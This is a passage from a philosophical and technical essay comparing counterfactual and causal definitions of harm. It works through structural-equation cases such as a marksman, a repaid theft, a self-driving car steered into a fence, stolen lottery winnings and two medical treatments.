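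The path-specific figures don't match this reasoning very well. The benefit along the route through Eve is 0, although one would expect a positive benefit there if the marksman fired because of the shot's effect on her. When only that route is open, Bob is still shot and Eve goes ahead with the torture, which can't make him worse off once he is dead. The equation therefore gives $y=1$, the same as the actual value, and the shot's benefit appears only in the total.

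A second difficulty is that the choice of figure depends on Alice's motive. Suppose she hates Bob and shoots him because she wants to be the one who kills him. Bob dies the same death and escapes the same torture, but the reason for preferring the total harm no longer applies. If the direct harm is then the relevant one, the same shot harms Bob if Alice fires out of spite but not if she fires out of mercy. Richens and colleagues could reply that both figures are correct in both cases and that the motive only affects which one interests us. But they also warn that someone who always used the same figure would miss a harm in the first story or wrongly find one in the second, which implies that each story has a right verdict before anyone chooses a figure.

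### Harm without strict harm

For the causal definition, let the default utility be 2, the utility of keeping both dollars or of surviving. Bob ends up with 1, so H1 holds. Eve didn't carry out her plan, so we may hold $T$ at 0. If we then set $A$ to 0, Bob gets 2. Alice's act is therefore an actual cause of Bob getting 1 rather than 2, so H2 holds.

With nothing held fixed, the alternative leads to an outcome worth 0, and $1 \le 0$ is false, so H3 fails. Alice therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, whether she is a thief or a marksman. In the preemption cases, H3 always held with equality because the backup would have done exactly as much damage as the killer. Here the backup would have done more, so H3 separates harm from strict harm.

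Beckers and colleagues say that this leaves room for the agent to argue that the act was justified as the lesser evil, because whenever an act harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. This follows because, if H3 fails, the alternative leads to something worse than the actual outcome, which is itself below the default. If the agent had taken the alternative, the act would have been available as a contrast with a better result, so H1, H2 and H3 would all have held.

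This works well for the marksman but has an odd consequence for the thief. If Alice had left Bob's pocket alone, Eve would have taken both dollars, so Alice would have strictly harmed Bob by not robbing him. An honest passer-by who could have picked Bob's pocket but never considered stealing would also have strictly harmed him. The thief can therefore give the same justification as the marksman.

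A modeller who wants to clear the marksman altogether can lower Bob's default utility to 1, on the grounds that a painless death was the best he could hope for. H1 then fails, because Bob's utility of 1 is not below the default. Beckers and colleagues treat euthanasia in the same way, arguing that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life disagree about the default. But with the lower default, Eve would not harm Bob either if she changed her mind and shot him painlessly herself, even though she had captured him.

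Beckers and colleagues don't adopt the lower default for the marksman. They mention the case only to object that Richens and colleagues defend their verdict with moral intuitions, whereas harm is supposed to be morally neutral. If it is neutral, saying that the marksman caused harm doesn't condemn her, and the distinction between harm and strict harm captures some of what people want to say in her defence, though it applies equally well to the thief.

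### Whether anything in the model separates them

The thief and the marksman raise the same problem as the backup gunman and the officer on the riverbank. Their models are identical, including the list of available acts, so anyone who wants different verdicts has to add something, such as a choice of paths or a different default utility.

The stories do differ in one way that a model could represent. The equation $a=e$ implies that Alice acts because Eve is there. This fits the marksman, who would otherwise have no reason to fire, but it is doubtful for a thief who was already following Bob. A modeller could write $a=1$ for the thief instead. This would not change either definition's verdict, because setting $A$ to another value overrides its equation, so what led the agent to act makes no difference.

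More realistic utilities don't obviously help either. Suppose surviving is worth 100 to the captive, a painless death 0 and death by torture $-1000$. The shot then deprives him of 100 and prevents a loss of 1,000. A rule excusing acts that prevent far more loss than they inflict might excuse the shot, but it would also excuse the theft if Bob has a thousand dollars, Alice takes one and Eve would otherwise take them all, since the theft has an even better ratio. Alice still made Bob lose a dollar, whatever else she prevented, so the argument for calling the original theft a harm applies just as well here.

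The available options may better explain the difference between the two cases. The marksman could only shoot or not shoot, but the thief could also have warned Bob, which would presumably have kept Eve away just as well, or handed the dollar back once Eve had gone. Either of these options can be added as a third value of $A$, with $y=2$. The thief's act then satisfies H2 and H3 with the new option as the contrast, so she strictly harmed Bob, while the marksman still did not. (This extension isn't in either group's papers.) The counterfactual definition can use the same option as the thief's default action, which makes the total harm $2-1=1$ without closing an arrow.

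If this is right, the two stories have the same model only because the modeller left out something the thief could have done. One can stipulate that Alice could neither warn Bob nor return the money, but this is a rather different story from the one in the marketplace, and it isn't clear how many people would still judge the thief and the marksman differently.

### The car and the fence

The option list is also central to Beckers and colleagues' main example of lesser harms. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert Bob, the driver, but the system allows drivers ten seconds to react and the collision is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. Bob complains that the car harmed him and says that if it had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle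 and been fine.

The manufacturer restricted the car to two options in such situations, which are to drive into the fence or not to intervene. Let $C=1$ if there is a stationary car, $F=1$ if Bob's car takes the fence, and $K=1$ if it hits the stationary car. Bob's utility $o$ is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. Leaving out a variable for the impact with the fence, which always follows from $F=1$, the equations are

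$$f = c, \qquad k = c(1-f), \qquad o = 0.5f + (1-f)(1-k)$$

This case has the same equations as the thief and the marksman, but with the utilities halved. So if the default utility is that of being unhurt, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. If the default action is not to intervene, the total harm is 0 and the benefit is 0.5. The direct harm is 0.5 if we close the arrow from the fence to the collision.

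Richens and colleagues don't discuss the car, but both reasons they give elsewhere for choosing a path favour using the total harm, by which the car did Bob no harm. First, the designers chose the fence because of its effect on the collision, just as the marksman chose to shoot because of the effect on the torture. Second, no other agent acts between the fence and the collision, so someone who excludes only routes through other people's actions would exclude nothing.

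Bob's model has a third option, $F=2$, in which the car alerts him. If he is right about his driving, the alert leads to a utility of 1. The contrast between the fence and the alert satisfies H2, and it satisfies H3 because $0.5 \le 1$, so the car strictly harmed him. Under the counterfactual definition, the total harm is 0 unless the alert is the default action, in which case it is 0.5.

Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute. They say that their analysis locates its source, which is whether $F$ has two values or three. But the alert was possible according to the story itself, and the manufacturer could include it in the model without conceding anything. All that the manufacturer needs to claim is that an alerted Bob would have hit the stationary car anyway, because eight seconds is too short. Then the disagreement is about an equation:

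| The model | Causal definition | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| The fence or no intervention | harm, not strict | 0 if the default is no intervention |
| An alert as well, and Bob would have avoided the car | strict harm | 0.5 if the default is the alert |
| An alert as well, and Bob would have hit the car | harm, not strict | 0 under either default |

This makes the case easier to decide, because a court can learn something about Bob's reactions from a driving simulator, while it would be hard to test whether an option belongs on a list. If the tests suggest that Bob would have avoided the collision with probability 0.3, the counterfactual definition gives a harm of $0.3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.15$ relative to the alert, and a benefit of $0.7 \cdot 0.5 = 0.35$.

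Letting the manufacturer restrict the car's options is troubling, because a car that can do less has fewer alternatives to compare its act with, and so is less likely to cause strict harm. The remedy is to have the variable represent the manufacturer's decision to rule out alerts at short notice. The alternative was to allow them, and by Bob's account of his driving, he would then have been unhurt. The design decision therefore strictly harmed him, even if the car, given its two options, did not. Beckers and colleagues report that the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland have recommended that manufacturers, not drivers, be legally responsible for crashes of self-driving cars, which makes the design decision the natural one to examine.

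All of this depends on H3. The 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm* omits that condition, so its definition would give the first and second rows of the table the same verdict of harm. It would also assign them the same amount of harm, $1-0.5=0.5$, because the best contrast under both models is an uninjured Bob. The manufacturer could then not use the definition to argue that the fence was the lesser evil.

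### Tear gas and a broken arm

When a better option is clearly available, both definitions handle these cases easily. In one example from Carlson and colleagues, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, but he could also have left Batman alone. Let $G$ be the number of eyes he sprays, and let Batman's utility be $1-g/2$ when $G=g$.

The comparative account, read literally, compares spraying one eye with spraying both and implies that the Joker benefited Batman. Under the causal definition with a default utility of 1, leaving Batman alone is a contrast for which H2 and H3 both hold, so the Joker strictly harmed him. The counterfactual definition gives a harm of 0.5 if the default action is to leave Batman alone, and 0 if it is to spray both eyes. However, the default needn't be what the agent would otherwise have done, and nobody would choose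 spraying both eyes as the baseline for tear gas.

In an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river, and Veronica accidentally breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out by it. Shiffrin says that Veronica harmed Betty because she could have pulled her out without breaking her arm. Beckers and colleagues reply that a modeller must first decide whether that was possible. If Veronica could only break the arm or let Betty drown, the rescue did no harm, because the only alternative was worse. If she could also have rescued Betty without breaking her arm, the verdict depends on the default utility. The rescue harmed Betty if the default is being saved with both arms intact, but not if the default is drowning.

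Suppose that drowning is worth 0 to Betty, being saved with a broken arm 0.8, and being saved unhurt 1. If Veronica could have brought about any of these outcomes, the case has the same structure as Batman's. Veronica and the Joker each took the second-best of three options, and under a default of 1 each strictly harmed someone. Beckers and colleagues consider the lower default quite defensible for Betty, since presumably all that mattered to her was getting out alive. But a default of 0 would also clear Veronica of harming Betty if she broke both of Betty's arms on purpose while saving her.

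The counterfactual definition gives a harm of 0 if the default is not to attempt a rescue and 0.2 if the default is a careful rescue. The first default has the same drawback as the low default utility, because it also gives 0 for the deliberate fractures. Counting only the effect that passes through the broken arm avoids this. Betty is then out of the water in the imagined world too, but with her arm intact, so the fracture alone counts as a harm of 0.2.

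### Two children, one of whom will die

The calculation that isolates the fracture closes an arrow to keep Betty out of the water. This raises the question of whether the causal definition also lets an analyst hold "Betty is out of the water" fixed as a contingency. If so, then without the rescue Betty is safe and her arm is unbroken. H2 would then hold even when Veronica's only options were to break the arm or let Betty drown, and the rescue would be a harm, though not a strict one.

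Beckers and colleagues block this by allowing interventions only on the complete outcome $O$, not on its parts. Being out of the water and having a broken arm are both parts of Betty's outcome, so the rule doesn't allow holding one fixed while the other changes.

Their example of the two children doesn't seem to respect this rule. Someone has to choose which of two children will live. If $X=1$, the first child lives and the second dies, and if $X=2$, the reverse happens. Let $L_1=1$ if the first child lives and $L_2=1$ if the second child lives. The best outcome is that both live, and the default utility is the utility of that outcome. The two outcomes in which exactly one child lives are equally bad, and the outcome in which neither lives is worse.

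Suppose the choice is $X=1$. Under the counterfactual definition, the total harm is 0 whichever child the default action would save, because the two outcomes have the same utility. For the causal definition, Beckers and colleagues hold $L_1$ at 1, since the first child did live, and change $X$ to 2. Both children then live, so H2 holds. H3 holds by equality, because with nothing held fixed, $X=2$ leads to an equally bad outcome. They conclude that the choice was a strict harm and present this as a subtle case in which their definition improves on the comparative account.

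But whether each child lives is surely part of the outcome. If $O$ includes both fates, nothing is left to hold fixed, the alternative leads to an outcome of equal utility, and H2 fails. A modeller could keep $L_1$ and $L_2$ as separate variables on which the outcome depends, but then "out of the water" can be a separate variable too, and the rescue that breaks an arm becomes a harm even when no better rescue was possible. Neither reading of the rule yields both of the verdicts that Beckers and colleagues give. Richens and colleagues also found the rule unclear, and wondered whether it meant that the definition was never intended for acts with several outcomes.

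The verdict of strict harm is also hard to accept by itself. By symmetry, choosing the second child would have been a strict harm too, and the verdict depends on a world in which both children live, which the person choosing could not have brought about. The case of the officer and the spy has the same pattern, and there Beckers and colleagues themselves found it implausible that the officer's silence caused the death.

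Both definitions give better results when applied to particular people. The second child would have lived under the other choice, so the choice strictly harmed that child, and the total harm is 1 if the default is to save the second child. And if somebody forced the choice on a parent whose children would otherwise both have lived, both definitions imply that whoever forced it did harm, without using a contingency or a closed arrow.

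### Barney's pills and the closest alternative

Barney has a painful disease. He can take Pill A on Monday and Pill B on Tuesday. He believes that Pill A alone will cure him completely and that both pills together will cure him only partially, so he takes only Pill A. In fact, Pill A alone gives a partial cure, and both pills would have given a complete one. Without Pill A, nothing would have helped.

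Let $A=1$ and $B=1$ if he takes the respective pills, and let $O$ be 2 for a complete cure, 1 for a partial cure and 0 for none. Beckers and colleagues assume that Barney would take Pill B only if he had missed Pill A, which gives

$$b = 1-a, \qquad o = a(1+b)$$

with actual values $a=1$, $b=0$ and $o=1$. Let the default utility be 2, that of a complete cure.

If we set $A$ to 0, Barney takes Pill B and gets $0 \cdot (1+1) = 0$. If we also hold $B$ at 0, he gets $0 \cdot (1+0) = 0$. Neither result is better than a partial cure, so H2 fails and Pill A did not harm him, which is the verdict most people would give. The contrast in H2 rules out harm here as it did for the surgery that brings only temporary relief, although this time the default utility was achievable. The counterfactual definition agrees with the causal one. With a default action of not taking Pill A, the harm is 0 and the benefit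 is 1.

The papers don't ask about Pill B, but the same equations give an answer. If we set $B$ to 1 and leave everything else alone, Barney gets $1 \cdot (1+1) = 2$. Not taking Pill B is therefore a but-for cause of a partial cure rather than a complete one. H1 holds because 1 is below 2, and H3 holds because $1 \le 2$, so by skipping Pill B Barney strictly harmed himself. Under the counterfactual definition the harm is 1 if the default is to take the pill and 0 if it is to leave it. Both results seem reasonable, since the mistake that cost him a complete cure was the one he made on Tuesday. (The combination of taking Pill A and skipping Pill B doesn't count as a cause of its own, because skipping Pill B satisfies AC2 alone.)

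Carlson and colleagues use the pills as a counterexample to causal accounts of harm, on which harming someone means causing a state that is a harm for them. On one popular version, a state is a harm for someone if they would have been better off without it. Taking Pill A caused Barney's partial cure. The closest alternative in which he isn't partially cured is arguably one where he takes both pills and is cured completely. This version therefore implies that the partial cure was a harm for him and that taking Pill A harmed him, which is absurd.

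Another of their examples produces the opposite error. The Joker has only enough tear gas for one of Batman's eyes, and sprays it. The Riddler has his own can and is tempted to spray the other eye, but decides against it. If Batman had not had gas in exactly one eye, he would have had it in both, because the Riddler would have joined in. Having gas in exactly one eye then does not count as a harm for Batman, and the Joker seems to have done nothing harmful.

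Beckers and colleagues reply that the problem comes from looking for the closest alternative, which Carlson and colleagues never define. They instead consider every value the act's variable could have taken and use the equations to work out what would have followed. In the second tear gas case, they hold fixed that the Riddler didn't spray, remove the Joker's act, and find that Batman's eyes are clear. They don't need to hold anything fixed, because the story stipulates that the Riddler would have left Batman alone if the Joker had. The Joker's act is therefore a but-for cause, and both definitions count it as a harm if the default is leaving Batman unharmed.

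This reply is convincing for the pills. The partial cure is an effect, and it would be absent either if Barney took neither pill effectively or if he took both. The equations don't determine which of these to use when asking how he would have fared without it, so someone has to specify which pill to change. Once they do, the complete cure turns out to be the result of changing Pill B, not Pill A.

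The disagreement over the car is instead about whether one may hold fixed that Bob's car didn't hit the other car, when only the fence prevented that collision. Beckers and colleagues regard the case as essentially the same as one in which Carlson and colleagues find no harm, and which the latter also use against causal accounts. Carlson and colleagues think a contrastive definition like Bontly's gets that case right, because the act doesn't cause a mild injury *rather than* no injury. Beckers and colleagues think it does, since Bob would have been unhurt if his car had hit neither the fence nor the other car. Comparing the act with every option doesn't settle this, because the manufacturer's model contains only one alternative.

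## Repaid thefts and stolen lottery winnings

Most of the disputes so far have been about what to compare an act with. Condition H1 of the causal definition can rule out harm whatever the act is compared with, because it requires the outcome's utility to be below the default. Richens and colleagues object that this requirement is a substantial assumption and leads to wrong verdicts.

### A theft that a colleague repays

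Bob has one dollar. Alice hacks his credit card and steals $K$ dollars from him. His colleague Eve sees this, takes pity on him and gives him $K$ dollars. Let $A$ be the amount Alice takes, $G$ the amount Eve gives, and $Y$ what Bob has at the end, which is also his utility. The story then has the equations

$$g = a, \qquad y = 1 - a + g$$

Suppose that $K=5$, so $a=5$, $g=5$ and $y=1$. Without Eve's gift, Bob would have been four dollars in debt.

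The default action is to steal nothing. If we set $A$ to 0, Eve gives nothing and Bob still has one dollar, so the total harm is 0. If we also close the arrow from the theft to the gift, $g$ stays at 5 and Bob would have had $1-0+5=6$, so the direct harm is $6-1=5$, or $K$ in general. If only the route through Eve is open, Alice still takes the money but Eve gives nothing, which leaves Bob at $-4$, so the theft benefited him by 5 along that route. The total is zero because the calculation counts Eve's gift as a benefit of Alice's theft, which cancels the direct harm.

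Richens and colleagues think that one person's good deed shouldn't by default cancel the harm another person did. We may want to punish Alice in proportion to the harm and reward Eve in proportion to the benefit, so we need to measure the two separately.

Under the causal definition, the obvious default utility is 1, because Bob started with 1. He also ends up with 1, so H1 fails and Alice did not harm him. H1 is the only condition that keeps the theft from being a strict harm. If Eve's gift is held at 5, Bob would have had 6 without the theft, which satisfies H2. If nothing is held fixed, he would have had 1 without the theft, which satisfies H3 by equality.

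A modeller can raise the threshold. Beckers and colleagues cap the utility of the contrasting outcome at the default utility $d$ when they measure harm, so the theft of five dollars does a harm of $\min(d,6)-1$ for any $d$ of at least 1. The table gives the harm for several defaults, and for a theft of \$20 that Eve also repays in full.

| Default utility | Harm of stealing \$5 | Harm of stealing \$20 |
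|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 21 | 5 | 20 |

The default must be at least $1+K$ to give a harm of $K$, so it has to grow with the amount stolen. Richens and colleagues object that the default should not depend on how much Alice decides to steal, and ask why Bob should expect to have more money than he started with.

Picking a very high default at the start avoids having to adjust it, because the contrast limits the harm anyway, but it also makes some failures to give count as large harms. A default of 21 gives the right figure for both thefts, and the same default applies to everyone else in the story. Suppose another colleague had \$20 to spare and didn't give it to Bob. If Alice stole five dollars from Bob, then by this measure the colleague harmed him by 20, four times as much as Alice did.

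### Whether the objection is really about blame

Beckers and colleagues accept that Alice did not harm Bob. In their retelling, Bob gets his money back and is "none the wiser". They say that calling the theft harmful regardless of the repayment makes sense only if harm is a moral notion, closely related to blame.

We can test this reply by removing the wrongdoing from the story. Suppose the wind blows five dollars out of Bob's hand and into a river, and Eve replaces the money. Nobody is to blame, but it still seems natural to say that Bob suffered a loss and that Eve made up for it. Michael Rabenberg (2015), in another paper called *Harm*, describes a bodily version of the case, in which someone breaks an unconscious person's arm and then returns it to its original state. Rabenberg judges the first act a harm and the second a benefit, and he tries to reach such judgements without considering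 whether anyone acted immorally.

The reply also doesn't cover Eve. The 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers and colleagues, defines benefit symmetrically to harm, so an act benefits someone only if they end up *above* a default, which may be higher than the default for harm but not lower. Bob ends up with one dollar, so if the default for harm is 1, Eve did not benefit him. That verdict has nothing to do with blame, and it is hard to accept because her gift got him out of debt. The paper doesn't discuss this case.

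Still, Beckers and colleagues are probably right that people feel Alice harmed Bob partly because she is a thief. If a child takes an apple from a market stall while her father, a step behind, pays for it, the equations are the same as for Alice and Eve, but few people would say that the child harmed the stallholder.

### The cost of closing the path through Eve

The apple case is also a problem for the counterfactual definition, which gives the same results for Alice and the child. The total harm is 0 for both, and the direct harm is the full value of what each of them took. To conclude that Alice did harm and the child didn't, a modeller has to use direct harm for Alice and total harm for the child.

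Richens and colleagues suggest leaving out routes through other agents' actions. This rule closes the arrow to Eve, but it also closes the arrow to the father. And if Bob's bank refunds stolen money automatically, no agent acts between the theft and the refund, so the rule does not close the arrow and the harm is 0. The rule therefore implies that Alice harms Bob if a colleague repays him but not if a computer does, which is odd.

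The repaid theft is weaker evidence against the threshold than it first appears. It is not a harm under the causal definition with the natural default, nor under the counterfactual definition unless someone closes a path.

### A stolen half of a jackpot

The second case doesn't have this weakness. A thief steals half of someone's lottery winnings. Richens and colleagues say that the thief arguably harmed the winner, even though having half a jackpot is arguably not a bad state. They use the case against accounts on which an act harms people only by causing something intrinsically bad, and they point out that a default utility similarly divides outcomes into good and bad.

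Suppose the winner had \$10,000 before the draw and the prize is \$100,000. (These figures and the equation are illustrative.) Let $W=1$ if the ticket wins and $T=1$ if the thief steals half of the prize. In thousands of dollars, the winner's utility is

$$y = 10 + w\,(100 - 50t)$$

In the actual case, $w=t=1$ and $y=60$. The winner would have had 110 without the theft, so the total harm is 50 if the default action is not stealing. The theft affects the outcome by only one route, so there are no other routes to close.

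If the default utility is what the winner had before the draw, $d=10$, then the thief did no harm, because 60 is above the default. Taking the whole prize would also do no harm, since it would leave the winner at the default of 10. A thief who took \$101,000 would do a harm of \$1,000. If the default is instead what the winner had after the draw, $d=110$, then H1, H2 and H3 all hold and the harm is $110-60=50$, as under the counterfactual definition.

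Beckers and colleagues respond to the repaid theft case in 2024 but not to this one. They could accept the verdict here too, which would put them close to Seana Shiffrin's view. Shiffrin, who proposed the case of the drowning woman's broken arm, holds that a billionaire who accidentally loses \$1,000 isn't harmed. Rabenberg finds this strange. He thinks the billionaire is harmed, though not severely, and that a theft of the same amount would add a wrong but no further harm. He also thinks a genius is harmed if a brain injury reduces him to average intelligence.

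Rabenberg's cases matter because Beckers and colleagues also want the same verdict whether a person or a forest fire does the damage. If the winner keeps the prize in cash and a fire burns half of it, a default of 10 implies that the fire did no harm. Appealing to the neutrality of harm can't make this verdict more plausible, since nobody blames the fire.

### Letting the default rise with the prize

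A better reply is to use the default of 110. Beckers and colleagues let the default utility depend on background facts, including the result of the draw, so it could be $10+100w$, where $w$ is 1 if the ticket wins and 0 if it loses. The default for a losing ticket is then only 10, so losing the lottery doesn't count as a harm. They don't apply this to stolen winnings, but their framework allows it.

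Beckers and colleagues also move a default in a similar way in *Quantifying Harm*. Their example is a patient whose medication keeps them stable, with a utility of 0.5, but doesn't cure them. The default may be full health at first, but they think 0.5 is a reasonable default once the patient has got used to the treatment. They cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues, in which people chose differently between options with identical odds and payoffs depending on whether they were in a low-value or high-value context. Rigoli and colleagues explain this by a change in the utility function. Beckers and colleagues say a change in the default would explain it just as well, and they call for experiments that could tell the two apart. The cited experiments concern choices, so they are only indirect evidence about when people would say that someone was harmed.

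This reply works only if the default changes at the right time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which adopts the causal definition of harm for use in AI safety specifications, describes the default as the expected or "normal" utility in the scenario. If that means the expected value before the draw, and the ticket had one chance in a million, the default is \$10,000.10. The thief may then take all but ten cents of the prize without doing any harm. And if a default falls when a patient gets used to being ill, it may also fall when a victim gets used to being robbed, so if an embezzler takes a little from the winner's account every month, the withdrawals could eventually stop counting as harm.

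One could always set the default at the person's level of well-being just before the act. This is close to the *temporal* comparative account of harm, which compares people with how they were earlier. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh defends that account against well-known counterexamples but concludes that it can't classify all harms correctly, so she combines it with a non-comparative account, on which being badly off is itself a harm. The clerk who keeps the golf clubs that a customer has paid for is a difficult case for the pre-act default, because the customer didn't have the clubs a moment earlier either.

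A rising default does not help with the repaid theft either. Bob had one dollar just before Alice robbed him, and the only reason to set his default at 6 is that Eve gave him five dollars because of the theft. Formally, the background facts also determine how much Alice steals, so a function of the context could return $1+K$. But then the threshold would depend on the act being judged, which Richens and colleagues object to.

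### Counting the loss before the repayment

For the repaid theft, a modeller could record Bob's money at two times. Let $Y_1$ be what he has after the theft and before the gift, and $Y_2$ what he has after the gift:

$$y_1 = 1-a, \qquad y_2 = 1-a+g$$

If $Y_1$ is the outcome, Bob's utility is $-4$, which is below the default of 1. Without the theft it would have been 1, so the theft is a strict harm of $1-(-4)=5$. The same calculation, with the same default, gives a harm of $K$ for a theft of any size $K$.

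Beckers and colleagues mention time-stamped variables only for preemption and don't offer them as a reply here. Richens and colleagues suggest keeping the default at 1 and making the causal definition path-specific, but say it isn't clear how to formalise that. Time-stamped variables give the result Richens and colleagues want without a new definition of causation.

But $Y_1$ covers only part of what happens to Bob, and Beckers and colleagues want the outcome variable to include everything that matters to his well-being. Suppose his overall utility is his average utility over some period, and Eve repays him after the first hundredth of that period. His average is then $0.01\cdot(-4)+0.99\cdot 1=0.95$. With a default of 1, the theft is still a strict harm, but only of size 0.05, and the sooner Eve repays him, the closer the harm gets to zero. This resembles the case of the heart attack that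 shortened Batman's life by only a millisecond.

Judging each moment separately would restore the figure of 5, but it would also make almost every operation a harm at the time of the incision, even if the patient later recovers. To avoid that, the modeller has to count a later recovery in the surgeon's favour but not a later repayment in Alice's, which is much like having to choose which path to close.

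Time-stamped variables don't make the theft of the lottery winnings count as harm, because the winner never has less than \$10,000. That case requires a higher default, while the repaid theft requires measuring the outcome at an earlier time.

### What the threshold does well

The threshold keeps harm from including every failure to do the best possible thing for someone. With it, Batman can keep his golf clubs, or give Robin the second-best set, without harming Robin. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, Alice's restaurant bill is \$100 and the customary tip is 20%. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and Beckers and colleagues set the default at 0.2. If Alice has only \$5 in cash and leaves all of it, she does no harm, because nothing better was possible. If she leaves \$1 of it, the harm is $0.05-0.01=0.04$. If she has \$30, any tip of \$20 or more does no harm. Without the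 threshold, a \$25 tip would harm the waiter, because she could have left \$30.

An extension of the example, not in the paper, also shows how the problem with the lottery arises. Suppose Alice leaves \$30 and the next customer pockets \$10 of it. The waiter gets \$20, as if Alice had left \$20 herself, so with a default of 0.2 the theft does no harm under H1. If the customer pockets \$15, the harm is 0.05, a third of what he took. H1 depends only on what the waiter ends up with, so if Alice can keep \$10 without harming him, a thief can take \$10 without harming him. One could raise the default to 0.3 once the money is on the table, but the reason would be that the money now belongs to the waiter, and neither the equations nor the utilities contain that fact.

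Philosophers also use thresholds to address the *nonidentity problem*. Some policies determine which people will be born, so the people who later suffer under them can't say that they would otherwise have been better off. One response is that people are harmed when they fall below some absolute threshold (Unruh 2024). The causal definition doesn't automatically avoid the problem, because H2 still requires an alternative under which the person would have had a better outcome.

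For these philosophers, falling below the threshold is enough for harm, whereas for Beckers and colleagues it is necessary but not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* describe a *disjunctive* notion, on which an act harms someone if it either leaves them below a threshold or makes them worse off by comparison. If the act makes them worse off but leaves them above the threshold, the comparison determines what they should get back, which fits how tort law normally understands harm and compensation. The lottery winner would be owed \$50,000. But Beckers and colleagues can't just replace their "and" with an "or", because Batman would then harm Robin by not giving him the golf clubs, since Robin would have been better off with them.

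## Risky treatments, investments and lottery tickets

Most of the cases so far specify what each act would have led to, but doctors and investors seldom know this. A drug may cure one patient and kill another, and nobody can tell beforehand whom it will kill. Comparing risky acts therefore requires an expected harm for each. Under both the counterfactual and the causal definition, this is the average of the harm in every possible background state. The two averages can differ greatly. If an adviser swaps a client's lottery ticket for another, the expected harm can be 1% of the prize under the counterfactual definition and 99% under the causal one.

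### Averaging over background states

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues start with a single background state. Suppose that an act, rather than some alternative, is an actual cause of outcome $o$ rather than $o'$. The harm relative to that contrast is

$$\max\{0,\; \min(d,\, \mathbf{u}(o')) - \mathbf{u}(o)\}$$

The harm of the act in that state is the largest such figure over all alternatives and contingencies, or 0 if there is no such contrast. The expected harm is the average of the harm across states, weighted by each state's probability.

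When Richens and colleagues restate this formula, they move a bracket and write $\min(d,\, \mathbf{u}(o') - \mathbf{u}(o))$. This caps the loss at $d$ instead of capping the utility of the contrasting outcome. The two versions disagree about the restaurant bill with a customary tip of \$20. If Alice has \$30 and leaves \$25, the original formula gives $0.2-0.25$, which is negative, so the harm is 0. The restated formula gives $\min(0.2,\,0.05)=0.05$, which counts a generous tip as a harm. The change is probably a slip, since Richens and colleagues use the correct version when they calculate the harm of the repaid theft, and Beckers and colleagues make the same slip in a proof in their appendix. The two versions agree whenever the actual outcome has utility 0.

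For the counterfactual definition, the expected harm is simplest when only survival matters. If life has utility 1 and death 0, it is the probability that someone dies under the act and would have lived under the default action:

$$P(Y_{\bar a}=1,\; Y_a=0)$$

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The disease in the case of the neglected patient kills half of those who go untreated. Richens and colleagues introduce their paper with two treatments for it. Treatment 1, the drug that the doctor failed to give, cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

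Their model has three independent background facts about a patient. Half of patients are robust and recover without treatment ($E_1=1$), 40% are resistant to Treatment 1 ($E_2=1$), and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2 ($E_3=1$). Writing $Y_0$, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ for survival with no treatment, Treatment 1 and Treatment 2, the equations are

$$Y_0 = E_1, \qquad Y_1 = E_1 \vee (1-E_2), \qquad Y_2 = 1-E_3$$

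In a group of 100 patients with these proportions, the 20 who are neither robust nor responsive die under Treatment 1. All of them would have died untreated, so if the default action is no treatment, the expected harm is 0. Under Treatment 2, the 20 allergic patients die. Ten of these are robust and would have recovered untreated, so the expected harm is 10%. The expected benefits are 30% for Treatment 1 and 40% for Treatment 2. In both cases, benefit minus harm is 30%, the gain in survival over no treatment.

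Beckers and colleagues agree that Treatment 1 does less harm, but put the figures at 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. They set the default utility to the utility of being cured and compare each treatment with both of the other options. Of the 20 patients who die under Treatment 1, 16 aren't allergic, so Treatment 2 would have saved them, and Treatment 1 is a but-for cause of their deaths. The other four are allergic and would have died whatever the doctor did.

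The same but-for comparison gives 16% for Treatment 2. Of the 20 allergic patients, ten are robust and six more would have responded to Treatment 1. The other four are resistant and not robust, and are the same four whom nothing could have saved under Treatment 1. The difference between 16% and 20% therefore depends entirely on how the causal definition treats these four.

Beckers and colleagues argue that when Treatment 2 kills a patient, it preempts the disease. The disease didn't kill the patient, so one may hold that fact fixed. The patient would then have lived without the treatment, so Treatment 2 caused all 20 deaths. Treatment 1 either cures the disease or leaves it alone, so it preempts nothing, and they say that holding an event fixed wouldn't change the outcome for the last four.

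They add that the details of the causal model aren't needed. But the details can change the result. Let $K=1$ if a reaction to Treatment 2 kills the patient, $C=1$ if a treatment stops the disease, and $F=1$ if the disease kills the patient. A model that includes the preemption (the equations are not theirs) is

$$f = (1-k)(1-c)(1-e_1), \qquad y = (1-k)(1-f)$$

where $k=1$ only if an allergic patient gets Treatment 2. Give the last four patients Treatment 2, and $k=1$ and $f=0$. With $F$ held at 0 and no treatment, they live, as Beckers and colleagues say.

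If these patients receive Treatment 1 instead, the disease kills them, so $f=1$, and no reaction to Treatment 2 kills them, so $k=0$. We may hold $K$ at 0 and switch them to Treatment 2. The outcome then depends on whether Treatment 2 stops the disease in allergic patients. If it doesn't, they die, and the expected harm of Treatment 1 remains 16%. If it does, they live, so Treatment 1 is an actual cause of their deaths too. Its expected harm then rises to 20%, and the causal definition no longer distinguishes the treatments.

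The published story doesn't settle whether Treatment 2 would work on allergic patients if they survived the reaction. It seems natural to suppose that it would, because it cures everyone it doesn't kill and allergy is independent of the other two facts. On that assumption, the contingency is a world in which an allergic patient takes the drug and has no fatal reaction, much like the world in which the officer attempts a rescue and the sharpshooter holds his fire.

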